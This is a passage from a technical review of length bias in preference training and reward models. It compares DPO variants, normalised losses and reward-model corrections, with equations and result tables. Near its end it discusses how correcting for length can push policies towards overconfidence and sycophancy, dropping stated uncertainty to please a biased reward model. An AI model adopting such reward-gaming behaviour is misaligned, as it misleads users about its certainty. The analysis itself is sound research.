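On the pairs with short chosen answers, DPO lowered the instruction-following score from 37.2% to 6.0%, while SamPO kept it at 33.9%. Both methods used the same labels, so the difference must come from the loss. But length predicts the verdict in every pair of this set, which is far from true of ordinary datasets. SamPO prevented most of the drop but didn't raise the score above its starting point, so it gained little from the short answers. On the full dataset, the two methods were less than a point apart.

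SamPO's effect on answer length varied widely. Training on the full dataset lengthened Tulu 2's answers from 262 tokens to 372 with DPO and 339 with SamPO, so about 70% of DPO's increase remained. A variant that averaged the log-ratios and multiplied by the mean length of the two answers gave 283 tokens, although its margin differs from SamPO's expected margin only in scale. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote 250 tokens per answer after DPO and 113 after SamPO. On Reddit summaries, SamPO produced longer text than DPO, 70 tokens compared with 54.

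In the same experiments, DPO did not lengthen the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (421 tokens before training, 422 after). Liu and colleagues also trained that model on UltraFeedback, but its answers grew from 326 to 393 tokens on the same benchmark. If summing tokens were enough to make answers longer, both groups should have seen growth, so the outcome evidently also depends on the training settings.

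Liu and colleagues' method, LD-DPO, keeps all the tokens but gives less weight to those past the length of the shorter answer. Suppose again that one answer has 200 tokens and the other 50. LD-DPO counts the first 50 tokens of each in full and multiplies the log-probabilities of the longer answer's other 150 by a number α between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the extra tokens.

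Liu and colleagues tested LD-DPO on the base and instruction-tuned versions of three model families. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, answers were between 8% and almost 40% shorter than after DPO, and the length-controlled win rate was higher for all six models. The best α for the instruction-tuned models was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the model. The surplus text therefore contained something that annotators had reason to prefer, and a loss that discards this text, as LD-DPO does when α is 0, removes useful information along with the bias.

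They also applied the correction to only one side of each pair. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, correcting only the chosen answers shortened the model's output by 41 tokens, only the rejected answers by 42, and both by 85. Long rejected answers therefore contributed about as much to the growth as long chosen ones, which is surprising if the growth comes from imitating long answers. The weight σ(−m) may explain this. When the rejected answer is long, DPO can reach a large margin by making its many tokens slightly less likely. The pair then loses its weight before the policy has learned much from the short chosen answer.

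### What the reference model does

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every answer initially has an implicit reward of zero, whatever its length. Length can affect the implicit reward only after training has changed the policy.

Without a reference model, a loss that compared answers' total log-probabilities would start with a gap due to length. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.7, a 50-token answer has a total of −35 and a 200-token answer has −140, so length alone creates a gap of 105. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities removes this initial gap.

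The reference model's parameters are frozen, so in the gradient formula π_ref appears only inside the margin, never in the bracket. It determines only how much each pair counts, not which tokens the gradient pushes up or down. This weighting limits how far the policy moves, because a pair loses its influence once the policy has moved far enough from the reference model to give that pair a large margin. The loss never evaluates answers outside the data, which fits Park and colleagues' finding that length bias grew worst on such answers.

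Length cancels out only at the start of training. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the reference model as an implicit length normalisation, but notes that the variance of the reward increases with length. If the log-ratios of n tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of s, their sum has a standard deviation of s√n, which doubles when an answer goes from 50 tokens to 200. If training also shifts every token's log-ratio by the same amount d, the sum shifts by n·d, which is four times as much for the longer answer. Dividing the sum by length gives a standard deviation of s/√n, so the rewards of short answers become noisier than those of long ones.

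The choice of reference model may matter less than these roles suggest. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained a policy of half a billion parameters with seven different reference models of up to 14 billion. Only one was a copy of the policy, so with the other six the implicit rewards did not start at zero. The choice of reference model made little difference to how well the trained policy distinguished chosen answers from rejected ones, on general data or on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety and helpfulness. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference model mainly keeps the text coherent and that the preference pairs supply nearly everything else. They used a length-normalised loss throughout and did not measure the length of generated answers, so the finding doesn't extend to length bias.

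### SimPO and length-normalised DPO

SimPO, a method that Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities. Its loss is still −log σ(m), but the margin is now

m = (β/|y_c|) · log π(y_c|x) − (β/|y_r|) · log π(y_r|x) − γ

The chosen answer's lead has to exceed the constant γ before the margin becomes positive. Dividing by length is essential here, because without a reference model the totals would differ by the hundred or so units in the example above.

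Averaging log-probabilities over tokens doesn't give both answers the same starting score, however. Suppose the chosen answer's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.8 before training and the rejected answer's have −0.6, perhaps because the chosen answer uses rarer words. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the pair starts with a margin of −1.4 and a weight of 0.80. If the two averages were swapped, the margin would be −0.6 and the weight 0.65. SimPO therefore starts by giving more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Length can still affect these weights, because the later tokens of a long answer are often easier to predict from the text before them, which raises the answer's average.

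Length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO), which Ahrabian and colleagues proposed, keeps the reference model and divides each answer's log-ratio by its length:

m = (β/|y_c|) · log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − (β/|y_r|) · log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) )

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the terms can be regrouped with the policy first and the reference model last:

m = (β/|y_c|) · log π(y_c|x) − (β/|y_r|) · log π(y_r|x) − γ(x, y_c, y_r)

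γ(x, y_c, y_r) = β · [ (1/|y_c|) · log π_ref(y_c|x) − (1/|y_r|) · log π_ref(y_r|x) ]

This is SimPO's margin with the fixed target γ replaced by a separate target for each pair, equal to β times the lead that the reference model already gave the chosen answer. (Ahrabian and colleagues omit the factor β from this target, although the algebra requires it.) In the example, the target is 2 × (−0.8 + 0.6) = −0.4. The policy's own terms also come to −0.4 at the start, so the margin is zero and the weight is 0.5, as in ordinary DPO.

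Because the target doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, SimPO and LN-DPO push the tokens of a given pair in the same direction and differ only in how much weight they give the pair. LN-DPO gives relatively more weight than SimPO to pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly, and less to pairs that it ranks wrongly. Ahrabian and colleagues expect this to make LN-DPO less sensitive to wrong labels, since a pair that contradicts the reference model is more likely to be mislabelled. The drawback is that LN-DPO also gives less weight to correctly labelled pairs that contradict the reference model.

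### Normalised losses compared with DPO

Ahrabian and colleagues compared the three losses on Phi-3 Medium, a model from Microsoft. They trained it on part of SafeRLHF and tested it on prompts from the helpful-and-harmless dataset, with a general-purpose reward model as grader. Each method ran with many combinations of settings. The table shows the best run of each, with changes given relative to DPO's value:

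| Measure | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length | 119.8 tokens | −15.9% | −22.9% |
| Mean reward-model score | 1.6 | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Divergence from the starting model | 55.0 | −26.0% | −20.7% |
| Win rate against the starting model | 60.7% | +2.1% | +5.0% |

Answers averaged about 101 tokens with LN-DPO and 92 with SimPO. Quality was nearly the same. SimPO's answers beat DPO's in 51.1% of direct comparisons, and LN-DPO and DPO were level. The normalised losses worsened more slowly than DPO when the settings were not ideal. But they also shortened answers less in less successful runs. Among the top quarter of settings, LN-DPO produced more very long answers than DPO did. Although the training data concern safety, the grader gave one overall score, so these results do not show whether shorter answers were safer.

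Other comparisons of SimPO with DPO show a much wider range of effects. Liu and colleagues found that SimPO shortened the answers of an instruction-tuned Qwen model by less than 2%. On the helpful-and-harmless data, Lu and colleagues' small model wrote 250 tokens after DPO and only 15 after SimPO. For example, where one answer in the data was "I'll give you the links", the SimPO model wrote "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO model's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time. On Reddit summaries, some of the SimPO output was ungrammatical and the win rate was 33%.

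The 15-token answers are some of the best evidence that a loss can create length bias by itself. The chosen replies in that dataset average about 80 tokens and are slightly longer than the rejected ones, so a preference for short answers in the labels cannot explain the result. The bias towards short answers must have come from the loss or the settings used with it.

### Stopping early to satisfy the loss

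*REFA* (2024) suggests a possible mechanism for such collapses. It introduces a reference-free method that learns from several good and bad answers to each prompt, using a loss based on length-normalised scores. It warns that a model can lower this kind of loss by learning to cut poor answers short.

At each position in an answer, the model divides its probability among all possible next tokens, including the marker that ends the answer. The text of a rejected answer is fixed, so training lowers its score by making its tokens less likely, which makes other tokens more likely. If the end marker becomes more likely, the loss falls even though the model has learned nothing about why the answer was bad. The model may then stop too soon when it writes its own answers.

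*REFA* adds a penalty to the loss for placing the end marker early in rejected answers. In the experiments, the target length was the length of the longest answer recorded for the same prompt. Early stopping is reportedly worst when the training answers vary widely in length, as they often do when other models wrote them. Reply lengths in the helpful-and-harmless data vary widely, with a standard deviation nearly as large as the mean. Early stopping is therefore a plausible cause of the 15-token answers, though Lu and colleagues did not test for it.

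Dividing by length does not prevent this process. A reference model might limit it by reducing a pair's weight once the policy has moved far enough, but LN-DPO pushes tokens in the same direction as SimPO and could start the same process.

### Current use and dispute

Recent work has tended to keep both the reference model and the division by length. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) keeps both and adds two changes. It sets a larger target margin where annotators recorded a stronger preference. The loss also divides the margin by a scale that a small network learns for each prompt, which is meant to reflect how uncertain the verdicts on that prompt are.

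Their paper proves that summed rewards can mislead even when the two answers in every pair are equally long. Suppose two prompts have answers of the same average length, but the lengths vary more from pair to pair on the first prompt, and the average reward gap per token always equals the same target. The summed gap still varies with length, so it varies more on the first prompt. The network wrongly treats this variation as uncertainty and gives the first prompt a larger scale. With per-token averages, both prompts get the same scale.

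Their experiments make it possible to separate the two ingredients. The table gives win rates against ordinary DPO on 800 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a reward model as judge. All four versions use the targets based on strength of preference.

| Reward | Same scale for all prompts | Learned scale for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Summed over tokens | 54.8% | 55.8% |
| Divided by length | 56.6% | 65.3% |

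Dividing by length alone added about two points, which is within the margin of error of roughly three points. Most of the gain came from combining this division with the learned scale. The combined method's answers were about 4% shorter than DPO's, so a preference for long answers does not explain its win rate. SimPO reached 58.9% on the same prompts. Each figure comes from a single training run.

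Results from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, count against dividing by length. Their method asks the model to judge each pair, measures how much attention it pays to each token while doing so, and gives those tokens more weight in the DPO loss. The total weight of an answer still equals its number of tokens. When they divided by length as well, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did worse on two of three benchmarks:

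| Benchmark | Without division by length | With division by length |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 52.1% | 44.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| AlpacaEval (raw win rate) | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| AlpacaEval (length-controlled win rate) | 60.8% | 62.0% |

Huang and colleagues point out that dividing by length effectively reduces β, the constant that ties the policy to the reference model. If β is otherwise unchanged, dividing the reward of a 360-token answer by its length has the same effect as dividing β by 360. But they raised β from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate, and 2.0 divided by 360 is about 0.0056. For answers of typical length in their data, the policy was therefore tied to the reference model about as strongly as before, so a weaker tie is unlikely to explain the lower scores. In Ahrabian and colleagues' experiments, which also used larger values of β for the normalised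 losses, LN-DPO stayed closer to the starting model than DPO did.

Huang and colleagues suggest that normalising the loss did harm because it corresponds to maximising the average reward per token, when the original goal was to maximise the total reward of the answer. Another possibility is that the normalised model wrote shorter answers and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked it down for that. That would explain why the only score that rose was the one that corrects for length. The harm doesn't seem to be general, since SimPO, which also divides by length, did slightly better than DPO on Arena-Hard in the same tests, though worse on MT-Bench.

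### What dividing by length leaves in place

Dividing by length stops the margin from growing merely because the answers have more tokens. It does not correct the labels. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The average loss on such pairs is

−0.6 · log σ(m) − 0.4 · log σ(−m)

where m is the margin in favour of the longer answer. This is lowest at m = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the calculation is the same whether m comes from sums or from averages. Both losses train the policy to reproduce the annotators' preference for length. They differ only in how large a change in token probabilities corresponds to a margin of 0.41.

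Nor does dividing by length make the ideal policy indifferent to length. If training could fit every verdict perfectly, LN-DPO would produce

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( |y| · (r(x,y) − c(x)) / β )

where c(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Length now multiplies the reward. Take two equally good answers of 100 and 200 tokens whose reward is 0.1 above c(x), with β = 10. The shorter one becomes 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model and the longer one 7.4 times, although the annotators liked them equally. For answers whose reward is below c(x), the longer one loses more. Under ordinary DPO, equally good answers would have kept their original odds. Real training stops well short of this ideal, so the formula doesn't predict which way answers will drift, but it does rule out the claim that averaging is neutral by construction.

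*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a one-billion-parameter mathematics model, including a stage that used LN-DPO with β = 5. The report claims that averaging the log-ratios keeps the training signal from favouring shorter or longer responses. After the LN-DPO stage, however, the model's answers were 19% to 59% longer on all seven mathematics benchmarks. On AIME 2026, a set of competition problems, the average length rose from about 24,000 tokens to 33,000.

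The preference pairs are a likely source of the growth. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones, so the policy learned to reason more like the larger model, which may well mean reasoning longer. Some of the extra length may have been useful. When answers could run to about 61,000 tokens, accuracy rose on three benchmarks and fell on four. One of the three was AIME 2025, where the gain more than doubled when the limit was about twice as high. Prignano and colleagues did not run the same stage with ordinary DPO, so the answers might have grown even more with its summed loss.

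## The view that length carries information and corrections overshoot

On the view in this section, it is a mistake to try to stop length from affecting the verdict, as both correcting the preference pairs and changing the loss do. Longer answers often win because they say more, so a grader that ignores length would make more mistakes than one that takes it into account. Removing the effect of length altogether overcorrects, leading a grader or reward model to favour short answers over better long ones. The proposed remedy is to let length count where it reflects content.

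A recipe with quantities and timings is longer than one without them, and also better. Zhao and colleagues, discussing the limits of their own correction, write that people usually rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that some users ask for a long answer.

Length is also useful evidence when quality is hard to see. Suppose that when two answers look equally good to a grader, the longer one is better 60% of the time. A grader that picks the longer answer in these cases is right 60% of the time, while one that ignores length is right 50%.

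This argument works for answers that already exist, and relying on length can help a grader choose between them. It is weaker for training, because a policy that earns reward for length can add words without adding content. The longer answer in a pair may then be better only half the time or less, so the same reliance on length can do damage in a reward model.

### Desirability and information mass

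The most explicit version of the view comes from Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They divide the quality of an answer z to an instruction x, as an evaluator e sees it, into two parts:

Q_e(z|x) ∝ D_e(z|x) + H_e(z|x)

D is desirability, the probability that the evaluator accepts the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition does not depend on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it as conditional entropy, which does not change when a passage is repeated and does not depend on whether the text is true. The answer with the higher Q wins, so length can affect the win rate only through H.

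To test the split, the researchers tried to change one part at a time. GPT-4 answered AlpacaEval's 805 general instructions in various styles and also judged these answers against its own ordinary ones. A style that made no difference would win 50% of the time.

Some styles changed desirability while entropy stayed close to that of the ordinary answers. Biased, contradictory, illogical, offensive and rambling answers all won far less than half the time, and instructions to be relevant or logical raised the win rate. The researchers also pasted the ordinary answer three times in a row, which added length but no information. The repeated version's win rate fell below 50%, although a judge that only liked length would have preferred it. Threefold repetition is an obvious fault, however, so the result is weak evidence about subtler padding.

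Other styles changed information mass. Both GPT-4 and a panel of 25 people who work with language models preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary ones to concise ones. This comparison can't separate information from length, because the detailed answers had more of both. In a more informative test, GPT-4 wrote to set lengths. Its win rate rose from 21% for answers averaging 146 words to 71% at 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913 words, even though entropy kept rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to a loss of desirability, such as weaker consistency, in very long answers.

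These experiments support the claim that both parts affect the judge's decisions. They don't establish that the parts combine by addition, as in the formula. D is a probability and H is an entropy, and nothing determines how to weight one against the other.

Putting toxicity in desirability (D), the part that does not depend on length, assumes that a harmful answer is equally harmful at any length. This is reasonable for the toxic answers in the experiment, which replied to ordinary questions in offensive, aggressive language, since an insulting answer is insulting at any length. But if someone asks how to make a poison, the information itself is the harm. Each correct step raises H and ought to lower D, so the two parts no longer vary independently. A grader that kept D fixed while H rose would rate the fuller instructions higher. For the split to be usable for safety, D would have to depend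 on how much information the answer gives, or information would have to count against an answer to some requests.

Hu and colleagues trace the preference for length to human labelling. They surveyed 14 preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. Ten reward models all scored GPT-4's detailed answers highest and its concise answers lowest. The survey is weaker evidence about people's taste than 14 datasets would suggest. In one dataset, GPT-4 wrote replacements for the chosen answers, so their length reflects how GPT-4 writes. Another pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, two are versions of UltraFeedback, and at least two more combine existing datasets.

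### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues' own remedy leaves the judge alone and changes what it compares. The ordinary AlpacaEval benchmark has one reference answer per instruction, averaging 364 words. Their version, AdapAlpaca, has five, which GPT-4 wrote to fit bands of 0–200 words, 200–400 and so on up to 1,000. A test answer of 520 words meets the reference from the 400–600 band. (A different approach, which a later section covers, keeps the single reference and adjusts the win rate by regression.)

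The table gives win rates for three of GPT-4's styles under both arrangements. The last style combines detail with relevance and logic.

| Style | Ordinary reference, GPT-4 as judge | Ordinary reference, people | Similar-length reference, GPT-4 as judge | Similar-length reference, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
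| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

When the reference was of similar length, people's preference for the detailed style fell from 11.6 points above an even split to 6.0. About half of that preference therefore depended on the mismatch in length. Some of the rest may also be due to length, because the length bands are wide. References in the lowest band average 146 words, so a 40-word answer is still compared with a much longer one, which could be why concise answers kept losing.

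GPT-4 and the human panel agreed to within about one point on AdapAlpaca, which Hu and colleagues present as its main advantage. One of their examples suggests that matching answers by length produces this agreement by removing a source of disagreement. A user asks whether a tweet is offensive, and the test model deliberates for about 600 words. GPT-4 preferred this answer to the shorter ordinary reference, but people preferred the reference. When the reference was also long, GPT-4 and the people agreed. They had differed on whether such a simple request deserved 600 words, and the matched comparison leaves that question out, so AdapAlpaca doesn't penalize a model that always writes too much.

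AdapAlpaca is more useful for checking how much of a gain from training is due to length. On AlpacaEval, DPO raised the win rates of three Tulu 2 models by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points, but it also made their answers about 40% longer. On AdapAlpaca, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so about 68% to 84% of the improvement remained when the reference answers were similar in length to the models' answers.

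### What uniform corrections cost

If the right length varies from prompt to prompt, a correction that treats every prompt alike will remove useful information from some verdicts. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this loss in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. They trained reward models on WebGPT, a set of long answers to general questions, in four ways: with no correction; with length-balanced pairs, as Singhal and colleagues had done; with a method following ODIN, which separates a quality output from a length output and discards the length output; and with their own adaptive method.

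| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when the chosen answer is longer | Errors when the chosen answer is shorter | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 0.51 |
| Length-balanced pairs | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | −0.07 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | −0.02 |

Balancing the pairs lowered accuracy by about three points, and ODIN lowered it by about four. Both methods more than doubled the errors on pairs where the longer answer had won, leaving accuracy on those pairs slightly lower than on pairs where the shorter answer had won.

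Bu and colleagues describe the pairs with a longer winner as "length-sensitive", meaning that the question calls for a long answer. Their example is "Explain to me like I'm five". In the experiment, though, they sorted pairs only by whether the longer answer had won. If an annotator chose a padded answer because it was long, the pair still counted as length-sensitive, and a reward model that correctly preferred the shorter answer was marked wrong. An overcorrected reward model would produce the rise in errors, but so would an unbiased one trained to disagree with biased annotators.

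Overall accuracy has the same weakness. The uncorrected model's error rates imply that the longer answer won in about 59% of test pairs, so always picking the longer answer would have scored about as well as the reward model trained on balanced pairs.

The adaptive method keeps the length output and lets the prompt decide how much it counts:

r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x) · l(x,y)

Here q is the quality score and l is the length score. Training pushes l to correlate with the number of tokens and q to be uncorrelated with it, and keeps the weights that produce the two scores orthogonal. The third output, w, depends only on the prompt. The model learns w from the recorded verdicts, without labels for which prompts need long or short answers, so a high w means that annotators tended to choose longer answers to prompts of that kind, whether or not they had good reasons.

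Bu and colleagues checked that w adapts using questions from several Reddit forums. They lengthened the chosen answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the opposite, and compared accuracy between the two versions. The gap in accuracy varied between forums, such as those for cookery and legal advice, roughly in line with the link between length and human ratings. ODIN's gap was small in every forum.

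The adaptive model was more accurate than both corrected models in five settings across three datasets and three base models. Compared with the uncorrected model, it was one to two points more accurate in two settings and 0.3 to 1.7 points less accurate in the other three. On conversations from the helpful-and-harmless data, balancing and ODIN barely reduced accuracy, from 63.4% to 63.3% and 63.1%. The accuracy lost to a uniform correction evidently depends on the data.

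Bu and colleagues also trained policies on these reward models, and GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of a policy trained on the uncorrected reward model. The adaptive version won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with answers averaging 228 tokens against 261. The version trained on balanced pairs won 25% and lost 45%, with answers averaging only 125 tokens. Within each half of the test, every reported percentage is a multiple of two, which suggests only about 50 prompts per half. With so few prompts, the adaptive version's lead could easily be chance. The balanced version's loss is harder to dismiss as chance, although GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers may have enlarged it.

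### Reward models that mark down padding

The mathematics test by Fein and colleagues, from the first section, avoids biased verdicts because solutions are checked against an answer key. The table shows how often the five reward models scored a correct solution, concise or padded, above a wrong one about as long as the concise version, before and after a correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution, before | Concise, after | Padded correct solution, before | Padded, after |
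|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were equally long, so its 83.7% on padded solutions came from length alone. The four recent models have the reverse bias. Padding the correct solution raised the share of problems on which AllenAI's model chose the wrong one from 19% to 44%. That is a serious failure, but all four models still chose the padded correct solution more than half the time, so they do not have a general preference for short wrong answers.

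Fein and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length, but they did not test this by training a model on uncurated data. The padding itself is another possible cause. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the longer versions and was told to explain each step more thoroughly and add context. The researchers checked the original solutions for correctness but apparently not the rewrites, so new mistakes may account for some of the lost reward.

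The strongest support for this view in Fein and colleagues' results comes from a second dataset, RewardBench 2, a benchmark of varied prompts. There, the rewards of the same four recent models correlate positively with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. These models score an answer lower when someone pads it, yet they score longer ordinary answers higher. We would expect this pattern if longer answers are usually better and the models respond to the content. A developer who saw only the correlation would diagnose a length bias and correct it, which would make the penalty on padding worse.

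### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues' correction works inside a trained reward model and needs no retraining. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The correction has three steps:

1. Run the reward model on concise and padded correct solutions to the same problems, and record h for each.
2. Subtract the average h of the concise solutions from that of the padded ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p that separates padded solutions from concise ones.
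3. For any new answer, remove the part of h that lies along p, then compute the score from what is left: h_corrected = h − (p·h)p.

The last step of a reward model is usually linear, so the score is w·h for some fixed weights w. The corrected score is then

w·h − (p·h)(w·p)

The factor p·h measures how much an answer resembles the padded solutions, and w·p is how much the reward changes per unit of that resemblance. The correction lowers the reward of padded answers if w·p is positive, as one would expect for DeBERTa, and raises it if w·p is negative. The same procedure can therefore correct a bias in either direction, which a fixed penalty per token cannot do.

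The correction nearly closed the gap between concise and padded solutions for AllenAI and the two Skywork-Qwen models, and narrowed it for Skywork-Llama. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and AllenAI lost about two points. Fein and colleagues do not count this as a significant loss because they allow a margin of five points. That margin is generous, since it equals the spread among the benchmark's top five models.

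They also had each reward model pick the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems. The correction raised the average accuracy of the picks from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the recent models changed by 0.2 points or less. Their penalty on padding is clear when the longer solution is nearly three times as long, but it hardly affects a choice among solutions that one model wrote in its usual style.

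On general instructions, the corrected picks beat the uncorrected ones for four reward models, with length-controlled win rates between 51% and 54%. For AllenAI, the rate was 46%. In this test, the direction p came from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. These answers differ in content as well as length, so the correction may also have removed some information.

The same tests indirectly support Bu and colleagues' claim that length should be treated prompt by prompt. An earlier correction, which fits a single relationship between reward and length to answers from all prompts, cut the overall correlation between the two from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation was 0.12 with that correction and 0.10 without any. The answers being compared always share a prompt, so the overall correlation can fall without the verdicts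 improving.

### Learning what a request for length means

When a prompt sets a length limit, such as 100 words, length is part of an answer's quality, and a reward model should account for it. In *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary reward models two suitable answers, only one of which obeyed a stated word limit. The models picked the right one about half the time, even though they were sensitive to length.

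Cai and colleagues also replaced each prompt with the words "empty prompt" or with an unrelated prompt. The reward models kept the same preference in more than 85% of cases, which shows that the prompt had little effect on their preferences. The researchers take this as evidence of length bias, but the models may have been responding to fluency and detail, which are also visible without the original prompt.

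Their remedy reverses the usual comparison. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model fixes the prompt and compares two answers. The response-conditioned version fixes the answer and compares two prompts:

P(x_1 beats x_2 | y) = σ(r(x_1,y) − r(x_2,y))

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the preference pair has a chosen answer of 180 words and a rejected one of 60. If "in 100 words or less" is added to the prompt, the chosen answer exceeds the limit, so it should score lower than it does with the original prompt. The rejected answer meets the limit, so it should score higher with the added limit than without it. Training uses both kinds of comparison alongside the original pairs. With only the first kind, the reward model could learn that any mention of a word limit lowers the score.

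It is not obvious why this should reduce length bias. Suppose the reward consists of a proper judgement q(x,y) plus a bonus f(|y|) for length. The answer is the same on both sides of the new comparison, so the bonus cancels:

r(x_1,y) − r(x_2,y) = q(x_1,y) − q(x_2,y)

The new comparisons therefore do not directly constrain f, and the model still learns whatever length bias the original pairs contain, so any reduction in that bias must be indirect. Cai and colleagues hypothesize that a model that learns to read length as an explicit requirement stops using it as a stand-in for quality.

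Cai and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4o to rewrite each evaluation pair twice, aiming to preserve the meaning, so that the better answer was longer in one version and shorter in the other. Most ordinary reward models scored no more than 60% on these pairs. The researchers report that their method did better than ODIN and other corrections across several base models, and that policies trained with a DPO version of it wrote shorter, better answers. Papernotes' *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, a machine-written summary of the paper, gives accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct of 55.6% without correction, 60.9% with ODIN and 72.4% with the new method. If those figures are right, the indirect effect is large. The method helps little, however, when the prompt contains nothing about length and the reward model must infer how much detail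 a reader needs.

### Telling information from padding

The main reply to this view builds on Lamparth and colleagues' argument that recorded verdicts alone cannot separate length from quality. Comparing only answers of equal length does not fully separate them, because the prompts on which two models happen to write equally long answers may be unusual in other ways. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a study of models adapted to different readers' tastes, compared outputs whose word counts differed by at most 10%, and cautions that such matching selects a subset and does not isolate a causal effect.

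Two interventions would settle the matter, one changing length while holding information fixed and the other changing information while holding length fixed. For example, the first could add 50 words of restatement to a 50-word answer about how long to boil an egg. The second would then replace the restatement with 50 words on egg size and altitude. A grader that responds only to information will raise its score only after the second change, and one that responds only to length will raise it only after the first. An overcorrected grader will lower the score so much after the first change that a wrong 50-word answer can beat the padded one.

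Several of the experiments above approximate the first intervention. Hu and colleagues' copied answers are the closest match, and GPT-4 marked them down. Fein and colleagues' padded solutions are a looser match, because the instruction to explain each step more fully could add information as well as words. By this view's standard, some of the padded solutions may have been better than the concise ones, which would make the recent models' penalty a worse mistake than it looks.

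None of them carried out the second intervention. Hu and colleagues came closest when they made answers illogical or offensive while keeping entropy similar, but this changed the quality of the information, not the amount. None of them measured whether readers learned more from the detailed answers they preferred, either. The human panel's preference for detail could therefore be a sound judgement about content, or it could be the same length bias that proponents of the first view find in the recorded preferences.

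## The view that removing length bias strengthens other biases

Lamparth and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to treat length on its own, as the three views so far do. Reward models also respond to other surface features, such as how confident an answer sounds and whether it agrees with the user, and these features are correlated with length. Correcting for length alone can therefore move the trained policy towards one of these other features, an effect they call reward bias substitution. They recommend measuring several biases at once in the answers that the trained policy writes.

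Suppose a model is uncertain when a bridge opened. It could write "probably 1932, though some sources give 1934", or just "1932". A length penalty favours the second answer, and so does a reward model biased towards confident answers. The policy learns to leave out uncertainty, although nobody intended this.

Each step has some support. Earlier research that Lamparth and colleagues cite found that models write longer answers when uncertain, and that reward models score an otherwise identical answer higher when it states higher confidence. Fein and colleagues found biases towards overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the same five reward models in which they measured length bias.

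### How a correction passes its own test

Lamparth and colleagues first define how much a reward relies on each feature. They take a fixed set of answers and find the weighted sum of features that comes closest to the reward model's scores:

r(x,y) = g_L · L + g_C · C + … + e(x,y)

L is the answer's length, C is its confidence, and the dots stand for any other features. The weights g come from ordinary least-squares regression, and e is whatever the weighted sum misses. The weight g_L is the reward's linear reliance on length. The simplest correction subtracts the length term:

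r′(x,y) = r(x,y) − g_L · L

If a developer now repeats the regression on the same answers, the weight on length must be exactly zero and the other weights must be unchanged, because the subtraction removed only the length term from the sum. Checking a correction on the same answers used to fit it therefore shows only that the arithmetic was right.

The correction may not fit the answers the trained policy writes, because they differ from the test answers. If the relationship between reward and length is curved, as Zhao and colleagues found, the weight that suits the test answers will be wrong for longer or shorter ones. But the correction can have side effects even if the relationship is linear.

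### An example with two features

Suppose the reward is a·L + b·C, with length and confidence each measured in standard deviations from the reference model's average. Both follow a bell curve in the reference model's answers, with a correlation of ρ. The policy that best balances this reward against distance from the reference model then has these averages:

average length = (a + ρb) / β

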